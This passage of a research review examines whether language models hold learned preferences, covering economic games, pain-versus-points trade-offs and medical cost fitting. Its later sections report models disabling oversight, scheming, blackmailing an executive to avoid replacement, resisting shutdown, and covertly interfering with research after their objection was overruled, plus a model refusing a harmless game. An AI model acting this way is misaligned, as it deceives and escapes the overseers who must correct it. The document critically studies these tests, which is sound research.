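The offers also depended on the model's assigned role. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot as an adviser to the first player, 16% when the prompt addressed it directly, and 44% when it was told to play the role of "Player A". Cook and colleagues attribute this to the change of perspective. However, only the adviser's prompt included a reminder that Player A's objective was to get as many points as possible, so the prompts differed in assigned objective as well as perspective.

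The researchers next disguised the game, a technique they call prompt masking. In one version, which has the same payoffs as the dictator game, a currency trader can offer to sell a holding to an institution at a discount of *p*, and keeps its full value if the institution refuses. Offers generally moved towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to exactly zero. Cook and colleagues did not estimate *α* again, but under their formula, a drop from half to zero means that *α* has fallen below 0.5.

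Other disguises had less regular effects. Phi 4 offered about half the pot in the original game and 16% or less in versions about a landlord reducing the rent, yet it gave a 53% discount to an acquaintance who wanted to buy yen. Replacing the acquaintance with a best friend hardly changed the discounts in any of the five models the researchers report, although they had expected models to become less generous as the social distance between the players grew.

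Disguising the dictator game also changes the situation it describes. In the original game, two people must divide a pot that belongs to neither of them. In the currency-trading version, the trader already owns the holding, so a discount is a gift to a financial institution. Someone who thinks people should share a windfall equally might not want to subsidise a bank. The models' written reasoning also suggested that the disguises worked partly by making the models less likely to recall economics research. The lower offers could therefore come from a different view of the outcome, from playing a trader, or from no longer recognising a famous experiment.

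Assigning a character directly had less effect than the role-play account predicts. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional profiles, including one of a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm. Differences between the profiles explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models for which they report this analysis. The models tended to keep to near-equal offers and justify them in character. As an accountant, for example, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and cited its professional values. These profiles had little to do with sharing money, and characters with explicit priorities seem to have more effect. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the priorities researchers inferred from models' choices in games correlated strongly with those written into the personas.

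Cook and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly. They wrote pairs of prompts about currency trading that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity, called a control vector. Adding this vector while a model played the dictator game moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. Subtracting it strongly enough led even Gemma 3 to make more equal offers.

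The vector came from prompts about trading but also worked in the original game, so the same internal pattern seems to influence generosity under both descriptions. This suggests that something general in the models affects their behaviour in the test. That could be a preference or a character, and the result can't show which, because the prompts in each pair differed in the character they assigned.

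### What robustness checks can rule out

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised similar doubts about studies that use surveys to measure a model's cultural values. These studies assume that the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a chosen culture. Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions and concluded that the method is unreliable without systematic robustness checks.

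Defenders of learned preferences reply that careful studies already include such checks. Mazeika and colleagues found similar rankings after translating and rewording their questions, and other researchers have measured the effect of presentation order directly. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested whether models favour their own writing by having them judge pairs of texts in both orders. Order decided a median of 40% of the items. Removing those items barely changed the findings in the four sets of results where this was possible, because order affected a model's own texts and other models' texts about equally.

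*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes a separate term for position and finds most of the bias in choices between options with similar utilities, so order works mainly as a tiebreaker. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten possible answers, each reflecting a different group of cultures, and rotated the order of the answers. Position had a negligible effect on how often the models chose each culture's answer. However, this result pools all the models, so one model's habit of choosing early answers could cancel another's habit of choosing late ones.

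These checks are good evidence against the claim that measured preferences are only a product of order or phrasing. They don't rule out the possibility that every version of a question leads the model to play the same character. Agreement between models makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out this possibility either, because models that imitate the same people or play similar assistants would also agree.

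### No preference, or one that depends on context

A stronger check is to change the task that surrounds a question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models make choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The task changed the results far more than paraphrasing or random variation did. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but rankings within categories varied substantially. Exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

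That shift may be smaller than it sounds, because exchange rates can magnify small differences in utility. If the slope *a* in Mazeika and colleagues' formula is 0.2, a change of only 0.18 in the utility difference multiplies the rate by 2.47. The result undermines claims about precise exchange rates more than claims about which outcomes a model broadly favours.

Both findings make sense if a model's utility for an outcome *x* in a context *c* has two parts:

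*U*(*x*, *c*) = *m*(*x*) + *d*(*x*, *c*)

Here *m* is the general value of the outcome and *d* is an adjustment for the context. If two outcomes differ by 2 in general value and the context can change the difference by at most 0.5, their order never changes. If they differ by only 0.1, the context can reverse their order. Trhlik and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since contexts mostly changed the order of outcomes within a category and not the order of the categories.

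The formula can describe any set of choices if a researcher may pick a new *d* for every context. It is informative only if the adjustments follow a pattern that predicts choices in untested contexts. Some adjustments do seem to follow a pattern. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes models whose values were stable overall but gave more weight to security in advice aimed at women and to personal growth in advice about careers. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, all five models ranked countries of the Global South relatively higher when writing a video script and relatively lower when given no task. If such patterns hold in new contexts, the models have preferences that depend on context; otherwise, calling the choices preferences adds no information beyond a list of the choices.

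What the researcher changed also matters. People want different food in summer and winter, but they still have preferences about food. Similarly, a model that shares a windfall but gives a bank no discount could have a single, stable preference about fairness. But a model that picks whichever option comes first has shown no preference between the two. The failures in *Incoherent Values?* are harder to reconcile with a stable preference than the change in offers between a windfall and a trade, because the only intended change made one option better, although the longer descriptions may also have affected the choices.

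Supporters of the role-play account can accept that these preferences are real and attribute them to the assistant character. The distinction matters in practice only when a model leaves that character. If the same preferences appear in nearly all the work a model does, researchers can call them the model's own with little loss of accuracy. But if a request for a video script is enough to change them, a test with no task measures them in only one context, which may not be the one in which people will use the model.

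## Do instructions replace the model's own weighting of outcomes?

An assigned objective is a more direct instruction about what to value than a request for a video script. If models adopted assigned objectives completely, their learned preferences would not affect their behaviour in tests. Some researchers have tested this by giving a model a goal and attaching something unpleasant to the best way of reaching it. Others assign numerical costs and measure how closely the model's decisions follow them. In both kinds of test, the instruction clearly affects the model's behaviour, but the model often stops short of the assigned goal or departs from it in ways the instruction doesn't explain.

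### Points against pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) gave nine language models a game with the stated goal of maximising points. A model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that number of points. The researchers then added a sentence, beginning with "However", that attached a momentary feeling of pain to option 3. Some prompts rated the pain from 1 to 10, and others described it in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Each model answered each prompt 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine chose 3 every time.

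A model that avoids the pain gives up one point, because option 2 earns 2 points and has no penalty. Option 1 earns fewer points than option 2 and is no less painful, so a model that weighs points against pain should never choose it.

| | Pain rated from 1 to 10 | Pain described in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched from 3 to avoiding pain | Switched |
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched, but returned to 3 at "excruciating" |
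| GPT-4o | Switched | Avoided pain more as it rose, without a clear switch |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at 1, always from 3 | Always avoided pain |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Chose 3 less often as pain rose | Kept choosing 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chose 3 slightly less often as pain rose | No significant trend |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | Always avoided pain | Always avoided pain |
| Claude 3 Opus | Always avoided pain | Avoided pain or refused to play |

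Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched abruptly. Each extra step on the numerical scale divided its odds of choosing 3 by about 16, so it would choose 3 about 80% of the time half a step below its switch point and about 20% of the time half a step above. Each step divided the odds by about 5 for GPT-4o and 4 for Command R+, but lowered them by only 10% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models represent how strongly different intensities of pain motivate a choice. They leave open whether this representation motivates the models themselves or only helps them imitate people.

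### Aversion or another reading of the instruction

Under the logistic choice rule, the switch point is the intensity of pain that a model treats as equal to one point. But the experiment never varied the number of points at stake, so a model could also be following a fixed rule, such as avoiding anything worse than moderate pain. Suppose a model switches at intensity 4 when it must give up one point to avoid the pain. If it weighs pain and points in proportion, it should switch at 8 when it must give up two points, whereas a model following a fixed rule would still switch at 4.

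The prompt is also ambiguous about what the user wants. Someone who sets a goal and then continues with "However, if you select 3" seems to be making an exception. A human reader might well conclude that the pain should affect the choice, especially as the points are worth nothing outside the game. A model that gives up a point could therefore be following this reading of the instruction.

Claude 3 Opus's refusals suggest another explanation, a learned habit of avoiding harmful topics. Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, and in one refusal it objected to encouraging "acts involving self-harm or pain, even hypothetically". In a second experiment, the researchers attached pleasure to option 2 instead of pain to option 3. Opus refused all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure and mentioned addictive substances in one refusal. A habit of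 avoiding harmful topics can explain both sets of refusals, but an aversion to pain can't explain why a model turns down pleasure. When the pain was "excruciating", Opus chose option 1 in 46 of 50 runs, although according to another passage of the paper it chose option 2 whenever it played. Option 1 gives up one more point than option 2 without reducing pain any further, so choosing it looks more like general caution than a trade-off.

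Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain but almost always took the extra point over the greatest pleasure. If they weighed everything on one scale, pain rated 1 would have to outweigh pleasure rated 10. Keeling and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, at least for Gemini, based on its training to avoid harm and be helpful. Avoiding harm favours avoiding pain, while being helpful favours pursuing the user's goal when nothing harmful is at stake.

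These explanations all concern learned dispositions. The models received identical prompts, so the prompt alone can't explain why Gemini always gave up the point while Llama 3.1 405B kept it when the pain was described in words. It is still unclear whether the models learned an aversion to pain or different ways of interpreting a prompt that mentions it. An experimenter could replace the pain with something harmless, such as a blue light with a brightness from 1 to 10. If a model also gave up a point to avoid a bright light, it would probably be responding to the form of the sentence.

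### Penalties aimed at the model

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain, an odd penalty for a system without a body, with outcomes that could plausibly affect an AI system. Depending on the version, choosing 3 now led to less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time to use as it pleased. They tested eight models at intensities from 0 to 10, again with 50 runs at each level.

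The zero level is a useful addition because a prompt with shutdown at intensity 0 still contains the word "shutdown", whereas Keeling and colleagues' control prompt left the penalty out. A model that avoids option 3 at intensity 0 is reacting to the word rather than the consequence.

Eight models and six outcomes give 48 combinations. Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of them, and 15 had a switch point within the range tested. Mikaelson and colleagues also classified each combination by the size of the effect and how steadily choices changed. By this standard, five combinations showed a coherent trade-off (the paper's introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four), and 26 showed none. They infer that current systems lack unified preferences.

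That conclusion doesn't follow from the absence of trade-offs. A model that always chooses 3 shows no trade-off, but it may have adopted the assigned goal and given the penalty no weight. This would be coherent, and it is what an experimenter who wants to set the objective hopes to see. A model that always avoids 3 also shows no trade-off, although it has failed to adopt the goal. The total of 26 therefore doesn't show how often models followed the instruction. The 22 combinations with unstable transitions are stronger evidence against a consistent weighting.

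Avoiding deletion can also serve the assigned goal, because a deleted player can't earn points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers varied whether more rounds would follow. A player that only maximized points would accept deletion in the final round and might avoid it earlier. The models' choices didn't fit this pattern, so future points are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The choices could also reflect an aversion to deletion, or stories in the training text about machines that resist being switched off.

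### Tracing the choice inside one model

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, looked for the source of such choices in the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Without a penalty, the model maximised points as instructed, but it almost never chose 3 once that option carried a pain penalty.

The researchers first trained linear formulas to read information from the model's activity. A formula could already separate pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly in the earliest layers. This is unsurprising, since the prompts contain the word "pain" or "pleasure", and formulas that used only word counts also did fairly well. The stated intensity was easiest to read in later layers. The researchers fitted and scored each formula on the same prompts, so the results may not extend to other prompts.

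Gemma's activity thus encoded the intensity of the pain even though the model avoided nearly all of it. This fits Keeling and colleagues' suggestion that a blanket tendency to avoid pain may hide a more graded representation. But Gemma's activity could also encode the number 7 in a prompt without the model giving it any weight.

To test whether this activity influences the choice, Bianco and Shiller made a control vector, as Cook and colleagues had, by subtracting the average activity for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts. Adding it changed how strongly Gemma favoured answering "2" over "3". They examined 16 of the model's 42 layers, and the effect was largest at layer 14.

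The intervention shows that this pattern of activity can change the answer, but not that it represents how good or bad an outcome is for the model. If it did, adding pleasantness should make option 3 more attractive when 3 carries the pain, and option 2 more attractive when 2 carries the pleasure. If the pattern favoured the same digit in both cases, it would more likely be linked to the digit or the wording. The average effect over all prompts can't distinguish these possibilities.

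### From costs to decisions

The pain game has no correct exchange rate between points and pain, so an observer can't calculate how far a model has adopted the assigned goal. Medical decisions allow a more exact test because the experimenter can state how bad each mistake is. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared how heavily a model's decisions weighted each mistake before and after they assigned new weights.

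A doctor can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive diagnoses a disease that the patient doesn't have, and a false negative misses one that the patient does have. If the probability of disease is *p*, diagnosing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Ruling it out has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative. If a false negative costs *r* times as much as a false positive, diagnosing is better when

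*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

When *r* is 4, the threshold is 20%. A patient with a 15% chance of disease should not get the diagnosis, because the expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 for ruling the disease out and 0.85 for diagnosing it.

An observer can also infer a model's weighting of outcomes from its threshold. Suppose a model starts with a threshold of 20%, which implies a ratio of 4, and the experimenter then assigns a ratio of 9, for which the threshold is 10%. If the model now switches at 15%, its implied ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. On a log scale, it has moved log(5.67/4) / log(9/4), or about 43%, of the way from 4 to 9. A log scale suits ratios because it treats a change from 4 to 8 as equal to a change from 8 to 16.

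In the experiment, the models could also defer the decision. Suppose that a false positive costs 1, a false negative 4 and deferring 0.5.

| Decision | Expected cost | When *p* is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | 1 − *p* | 0.85 |
| Rule it out | 4*p* | 0.60 |
| Defer | 0.5 | 0.50 |

With these penalties, the best policy is to rule out the disease when its probability is below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnose it above 50%. The two thresholds together determine both penalty ratios.

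### Measuring beliefs and fitting costs

A threshold reveals how a model weighs outcomes only if the observer knows what probability the model assigned to each patient's having the condition. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. They tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on short patient descriptions. Depending on the case, the models judged whether the patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever, or colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from large sets of real records, and clinicians had specified the probabilities behind the fever and colic cases.

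The decision prompt asked whether the model could decide, and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers counted a "No" to the first question as deferring. They then used the logistic choice rule, extended to three options, to find the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, as with other utilities.

To check the fit, they used the model's stated probability and fitted costs to calculate the best decision for each patient, then counted how often the model had chosen it.

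| Decisions matched | GPT-5 High | GPT-5 Minimal | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the model recommended | 58.0% | 24.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Fitted costs, original prompt | 74.6% | 82.2% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Fitted costs, new costs assigned | 77.3% | 77.4% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Fitted costs, model's own probability supplied | 100.0% | 86.9% | 94.5% | 85.0% |

Choosing at random among three decisions would match about a third of the time. The figures for the original prompt are well above that, but they don't necessarily mean that the models weighed both kinds of mistake. In some settings a model deferred almost every time, and a very low penalty for deferring is enough to match that behaviour. If a model always defers, we can't tell from its decisions how it weighs false negatives against false positives, because any ratio fits. Its answers to the second question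 could help, since the probability at which they change from "No" to "Yes" gives the ratio directly.

As in the poker example, the stated probability may not be the one behind the decision. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median cost ratios for the original prompt changed by at most 2.5%. Averaging five separate answers for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. Random errors are therefore not a serious problem, but systematic ones could be. For example, if a model fully adopted the assigned ratio of 9 but reported 15% for patients it treated as having a 10% chance of disease, its implied ratio would appear to be 5.7, and neither check would detect the error.

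The researchers also asked for probabilities in a prompt that contained the costs, which shouldn't affect how likely a disease is. Llama's new answers typically differed from its original ones by 22 percentage points, compared with 10 points when the researchers repeated the original question. For DeepSeek, the figures were 16 and 9. An instruction about costs can therefore change a model's stated beliefs. When the researchers used these new probabilities instead, the ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs was broadly similar except for Llama, where it typically differed by about 0.6.

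### Assigning different costs

Yamin and colleagues next put several sets of costs in the prompt and fitted the models' costs again. They scored each ratio by how far it had moved toward the assigned value, with 0% for no change and 100% for reaching that value, and counted 80% to 120% as on target. The model in the example above, at 43%, would have undershot.

The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many missed the target. GPT-5 High was on target most often, though 12.5% of its ratios moved away from the assigned value. This share was 25% for GPT-5 Minimal, which was the most likely to undershoot. DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often, while Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. Movement in the wrong direction was more common for the ratio between the two kinds of mistake than for the cost of deferring.

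Undershooting could be a compromise between the assigned costs and the model's own. If the model in the example always moved 43% of the way on a log scale, an assigned ratio of 1 would lower its implied ratio from 4 to 2.2, and an assigned ratio of 20 would raise it to about 8. Such a pattern across many assigned values would be good evidence that an earlier weighting persists under the instruction. But compromise can't explain why some models overshot or moved the wrong way, because a compromise always falls between the old ratio and the assigned one. Those models may have misapplied the costs or responded to something else in the prompt.

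Some movements away from the target may look worse than they are, because the score depends on how far the model started from the target. If the assigned ratio is 9 and the model's estimated ratio falls from 8.5 to 8, the score is about −106%, even though the change is small and may be due to chance. The direction of movement is more informative when the original and assigned ratios are far apart.

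Even with these problems, after the researchers assigned new costs, the fitted costs matched 74% to 77% of the models' decisions. The decisions were thus about as consistent as before, or more so for Llama, but they often reflected costs other than the assigned ones. An experimenter who assumed that a model had adopted the assigned costs would mistake some of its remaining tendencies for errors.

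### The costs that models recommend

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly how they weighted errors, which would be easier than inferring the weights from their decisions. All the models gave false negatives a much higher relative weight in their answers than their decisions implied. Their stated weights matched between 24% and 58% of decisions. Asking about a particular patient rather than the disease in general slightly improved the match for Llama but worsened it for DeepSeek.

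The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. The gap is still large, particularly for GPT-5 Minimal, whose stated costs matched none of its diabetes decisions while its fitted costs matched 98.6%.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly. However, they asked the models what the relative costs "should be" in a clinical decision support system. A doctor might recommend one set of costs for such a system and act on another without being wrong about either. The result shows that stated costs are a poor guide to a model's decisions, but to test self-knowledge, researchers would have to ask the model which costs it had used.

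### Predicting the effect of an instruction

If the fitted costs describe how a model decides, they should also predict how much it would gain from a new instruction. Yamin and colleagues simulated a decision-maker with the model's stated probabilities and original costs, and added up the assigned costs of its mistakes and deferrals. They then repeated this with a simulated decision-maker that used the assigned costs to decide. The predicted gain was the percentage fall in the total, so a fall from 50 to 30 would be a gain of 40%. They compared this prediction with the real model's gain when they put the assigned costs in its prompt.

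The correlation between predicted and realised gains was 0.56. Models whose original costs were further from the assigned ones generally improved more, as the method predicts. But the same pattern could arise even if the exact numbers have little effect on a model's decisions. When a model defers too often and the assigned cost of deferring is high, any prompt that makes it defer less will produce a gain.

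When the researchers used the costs fitted after the instruction instead of the assigned ones, the correlation rose to 0.91. They attribute most of the original prediction error to the models not fully adopting the assigned costs. This is plausible, but the fitted costs come from the same decisions they are used to predict, so the 0.91 is not a forecast. It mainly confirms that a few cost ratios summarise those decisions well.

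### When a probability changes the costs

Supplying better probabilities should improve a model's decisions without changing how it weighs mistakes. To test this, Yamin and colleagues added the correct probability of disease to the original prompt and predicted the improvement, assuming that the weights the model gave to mistakes and to deferring stayed the same. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, so the models tended to improve slightly less where the method predicted more. Re-estimating the weights after supplying the probabilities raised the correlation to 0.75. The models now deferred less, as if they had become more averse to deferring.

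The same thing happened when the researchers supplied the probability that the model itself had given in another conversation. This added no new information about the patient, yet the model's implied costs changed substantially. GPT-5 High's decisions then matched those implied by its fitted costs every time, compared with 74.6% of the time under the original prompt. The model seems to apply a clear threshold when it is given a probability. Under the original prompt, it may not be using its stated probability at all, in which case the costs fitted to those decisions are unreliable.

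A small difference between the prompts may also have contributed. The original prompt illustrated the answer format with "Can decide: No", while the prompts that supplied a probability or assigned costs used "Can decide: Yes". A model that copied the example would defer more under the original prompt, so it would seem less willing to defer whenever the researchers added anything. This could exaggerate the effect of the probabilities and of some of the assigned costs. Comparing one set of assigned costs with another would avoid the problem, because those prompts all used the same example.

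## Does misconduct in safety tests come from the assigned goal?

Yamin and colleagues assigned their costs in neutral terms. Safety researchers often assign goals much more forcefully, then watch whether a model will lie, sabotage work or resist shutdown to reach them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a well-known set of such tests in December 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a model was given the goal of making public transport more efficient. Its instructions included "Nothing else matters. Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all costs". The model then came across information suggesting that its developers wanted something else, and it had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism, which some models did.

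Researchers call this scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what people intended. Apollo's results show that the models could scheme, but not what preferences they had learned. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can overrule the model or switch it off, so a model with no preferences of its own might resist its developers solely to achieve its assigned goal. Without the strong wording, Apollo found only rare cases of scheming. The wording therefore seems to matter, although the model still had an assigned goal in those versions.

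Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think researchers should first rule out the mundane explanation that models follow instructions. They compare the field to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, which lost credibility when videos showed trainers unknowingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. They also suggest a control with a harmless story. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as it wavers between a task and a shutdown command, conflicting instructions are enough to explain both.

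### Crossing a goal with a threat

An experimenter can separate the effect of an assigned goal from that of other motives by using a factorial design with four versions of one scenario. One version has only an assigned goal, one has only a threat to the model, one has both and one has neither. The threat could be a plan to replace the model. The misconduct rates below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
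|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Threat only | 6% | 35% |
| Goal only | 10% | 10% |
| Goal and threat | 40% | 40% |

Both models would get the same score on a test that always included a goal and a threat, but the other rows show that they differ. For model A, assigning a goal adds 8 points without a threat and 34 with one, so the goal's main effect is the average, 21 points. The threat adds 4 points without a goal and 30 with one, so its main effect is 17 points. The interaction is the difference between 30 and 4, which is 26 points. Model A resists replacement mostly when it has a goal to protect, and the threat's main effect of 17 points greatly overstates how much it resists replacement without one.

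For model B, the threat adds 33 points without an assigned goal and 30 with one. The model's resistance hardly depends on the goal, so the reason for the resistance probably predates the test.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure misconduct. If the goal and the threat each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of misconduct under the logistic choice rule, Model A would misbehave in about 26% of runs with both. Only the rise from 26% to 40% would then need a further explanation.

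Even the threat-only version doesn't isolate a wish to survive. A model without a goal in its prompt still has a role, and training may have made it tend to be helpful. It could resist replacement to keep helping, which would be a learned preference but not one for its own survival.

### Goals and pressure in 400 scenarios

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests these four versions on 400 scenarios in which an AI agent does an ordinary task with software tools. The threat, which the paper calls pressure, is a warning about what will happen if the agent fails, such as the end of its contract.

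| | Runs labelled as scheming |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22% to 32%, depending on the model |
| Pressure only | 2 to 8.5 points higher |
| Goal only | 74% to 81% |
| Goal and pressure | Little further increase |

The assigned goal had by far the largest effect, but these goals were much less innocent than improving public transport. In the paper's example, the prompt gives a bank's security auditor the long-term goal of creating dependencies "that ensure your continued deployment". The researchers counted a run as scheming if the model pursued an improper long-term goal and did so covertly, so a model that obeyed the prompt would already meet the first condition. The experiment is good evidence that models will pursue a bad goal when given one, but weaker evidence that a harmless goal would lead them to scheme.

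The rates with neither factor look like a learned tendency, but two features of the method may inflate them. First, Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in a trial version that included a goal and a hint to pursue it, which favours scenarios with obvious opportunities. Second, they used a language model as the judge. Compared with human labels, it missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83%. Together, these figures imply that it flagged every run in the comparison, including the 17% where people found no scheming. If the judge makes similar mistakes in all four versions, the differences between them are more reliable than the rates themselves.

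Another comparison suggests that training matters. When given a goal and a light hint encouraging them to pursue it, two Qwen models schemed in about 99% of runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 63%, compared with 76% when given a goal alone. The models responded differently to the same encouragement, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

### Blackmail without an assigned goal

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment varied the assigned goal and the threat of replacement. Anthropic uses the term for harmful conduct by AI agents against the organisations that deploy them. In the best-known scenario, an agent at a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models in this role threatened to reveal the affair.

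Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the emails stated that the replacement would have the same priorities. This condition, the threat-only row of the table, is the most relevant to learned preferences because the models had no assigned goal to advance and were not facing replacement by a model with different aims.

The models' written reasoning did not make clear why they did it. Some argued that removing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Others doubted that the replacement had the same priorities, and a few appealed directly to the importance of self-preservation. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, poor reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

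Summerfield and colleagues add that the scenario put the model under strong pressure and left it no other way to meet its goal. A planned replacement and a compromising secret in the same inbox also resemble the start of a thriller, and a model that has learned from thrillers may continue the plot. An experimenter could test this explanation by keeping the threat and the secret but giving the model a proper way to object, so that a model that only wanted to avoid replacement could do so without blackmail.

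Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies, including this one. They asked whether each test measures the property it claims to measure, covers all of it and generalises to real use. They found two studies on self-preservation and rated both "proceed with caution" on all three questions. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a judgement of the evidence and does not mean that self-preservation is improbable. The models they assessed date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since reported much less misconduct by its newer models in the original blackmail tests.

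### The shutdown dispute

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that several models sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained this better than self-preservation, according to a summary by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety.

In the test, a model worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine, so it couldn't both comply and hand in its answers. The Google DeepMind researchers ran their own version on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each set of instructions.

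| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs. The researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions.

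Palisade got different results from its own clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports resistance rates of up to 97% in some of Palisade's tests, even when models were explicitly told not to interfere. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test and found it less effective than their own. A few words about priorities can therefore change the result a great deal, which would be surprising if the models had a strong drive to survive.

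A weak preference could remain undetected, because when an instruction is strong enough to produce perfect compliance, a threat of deletion has no visible effect unless it overcomes that instruction. Smith wanted rewards large enough to outweigh a subject's other motives, and a firm instruction about shutdown can also outweigh them. The version with the finished task is more informative because the model had nothing left to protect, but it still contained a direct request to shut down. An experimenter could instead offer two equally good ways of finishing the task, one of which leads to the model's replacement, and let the model choose.

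Researchers would also need to know that such a test can detect a preference for survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to argue that shutdown would waste accumulated context and unfinished work. The strongest version of this training generalised to 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. If one of these models picked the two options equally often, the test would be too insensitive to show much about ordinary models.

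Swapping the model's role would provide another control. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark in which a model decides on a software upgrade, once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. A model that invents costs of switching only when it would be the one replaced shows a bias towards itself, or at least towards its assigned role. To tell these apart, the experimenter could have the model defend the position of an unrelated program.

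A model that disables a shutdown mechanism to finish a task is still unsafe, but the reason for its resistance affects the remedy. A developer can remove resistance that comes from an assigned goal by rewriting the prompt, whereas a learned preference for survival could reappear in any situation the prompt doesn't cover.

### Research that models objected to

The assigned goal gave the model a reason to misbehave in Apollo's tests, but in some scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the assigned task gave it a reason against misbehaving. In one, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company, on a fictional project to remove certain internal representations from another model. The next step was to target representations involved in introspection. The agent had objected that this would leave the other model unable to withdraw its consent,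 but the project lead had overruled the objection.

The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, hiding what it had done in 11 and telling the team in the other eight. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was common, however, ranging from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 for Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty runs give only rough estimates, so a model that never hid anything could still do so up to about 16% of the time.

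Obedience to the assigned task can't explain this interference, since the team had told the model to carry out the experiment. In that respect, the scenario is better evidence of a learned preference than a test in which the model is told to succeed at all costs. But the scenario also gave the model a motive. The model found messages in which it had already objected, and it learned that the lead had restricted its right to post. A model that plays whatever character the conversation implies might interfere because that character would.

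A factorial experiment could separate the two explanations by independently varying whether the research is objectionable or harmless and whether the earlier objections are included. If models interfered with objectionable research even without the earlier objections, the concern would probably be their own. If they also interfered after losing an argument about something harmless, such as the colours of a chart, the written history would be enough to explain the interference. Attributing the objections to a human colleague would show whether it matters that the model supposedly wrote them.

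Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by searching for failures, mainly in Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against ranking the models. A different scenario might expose another model's weaknesses.

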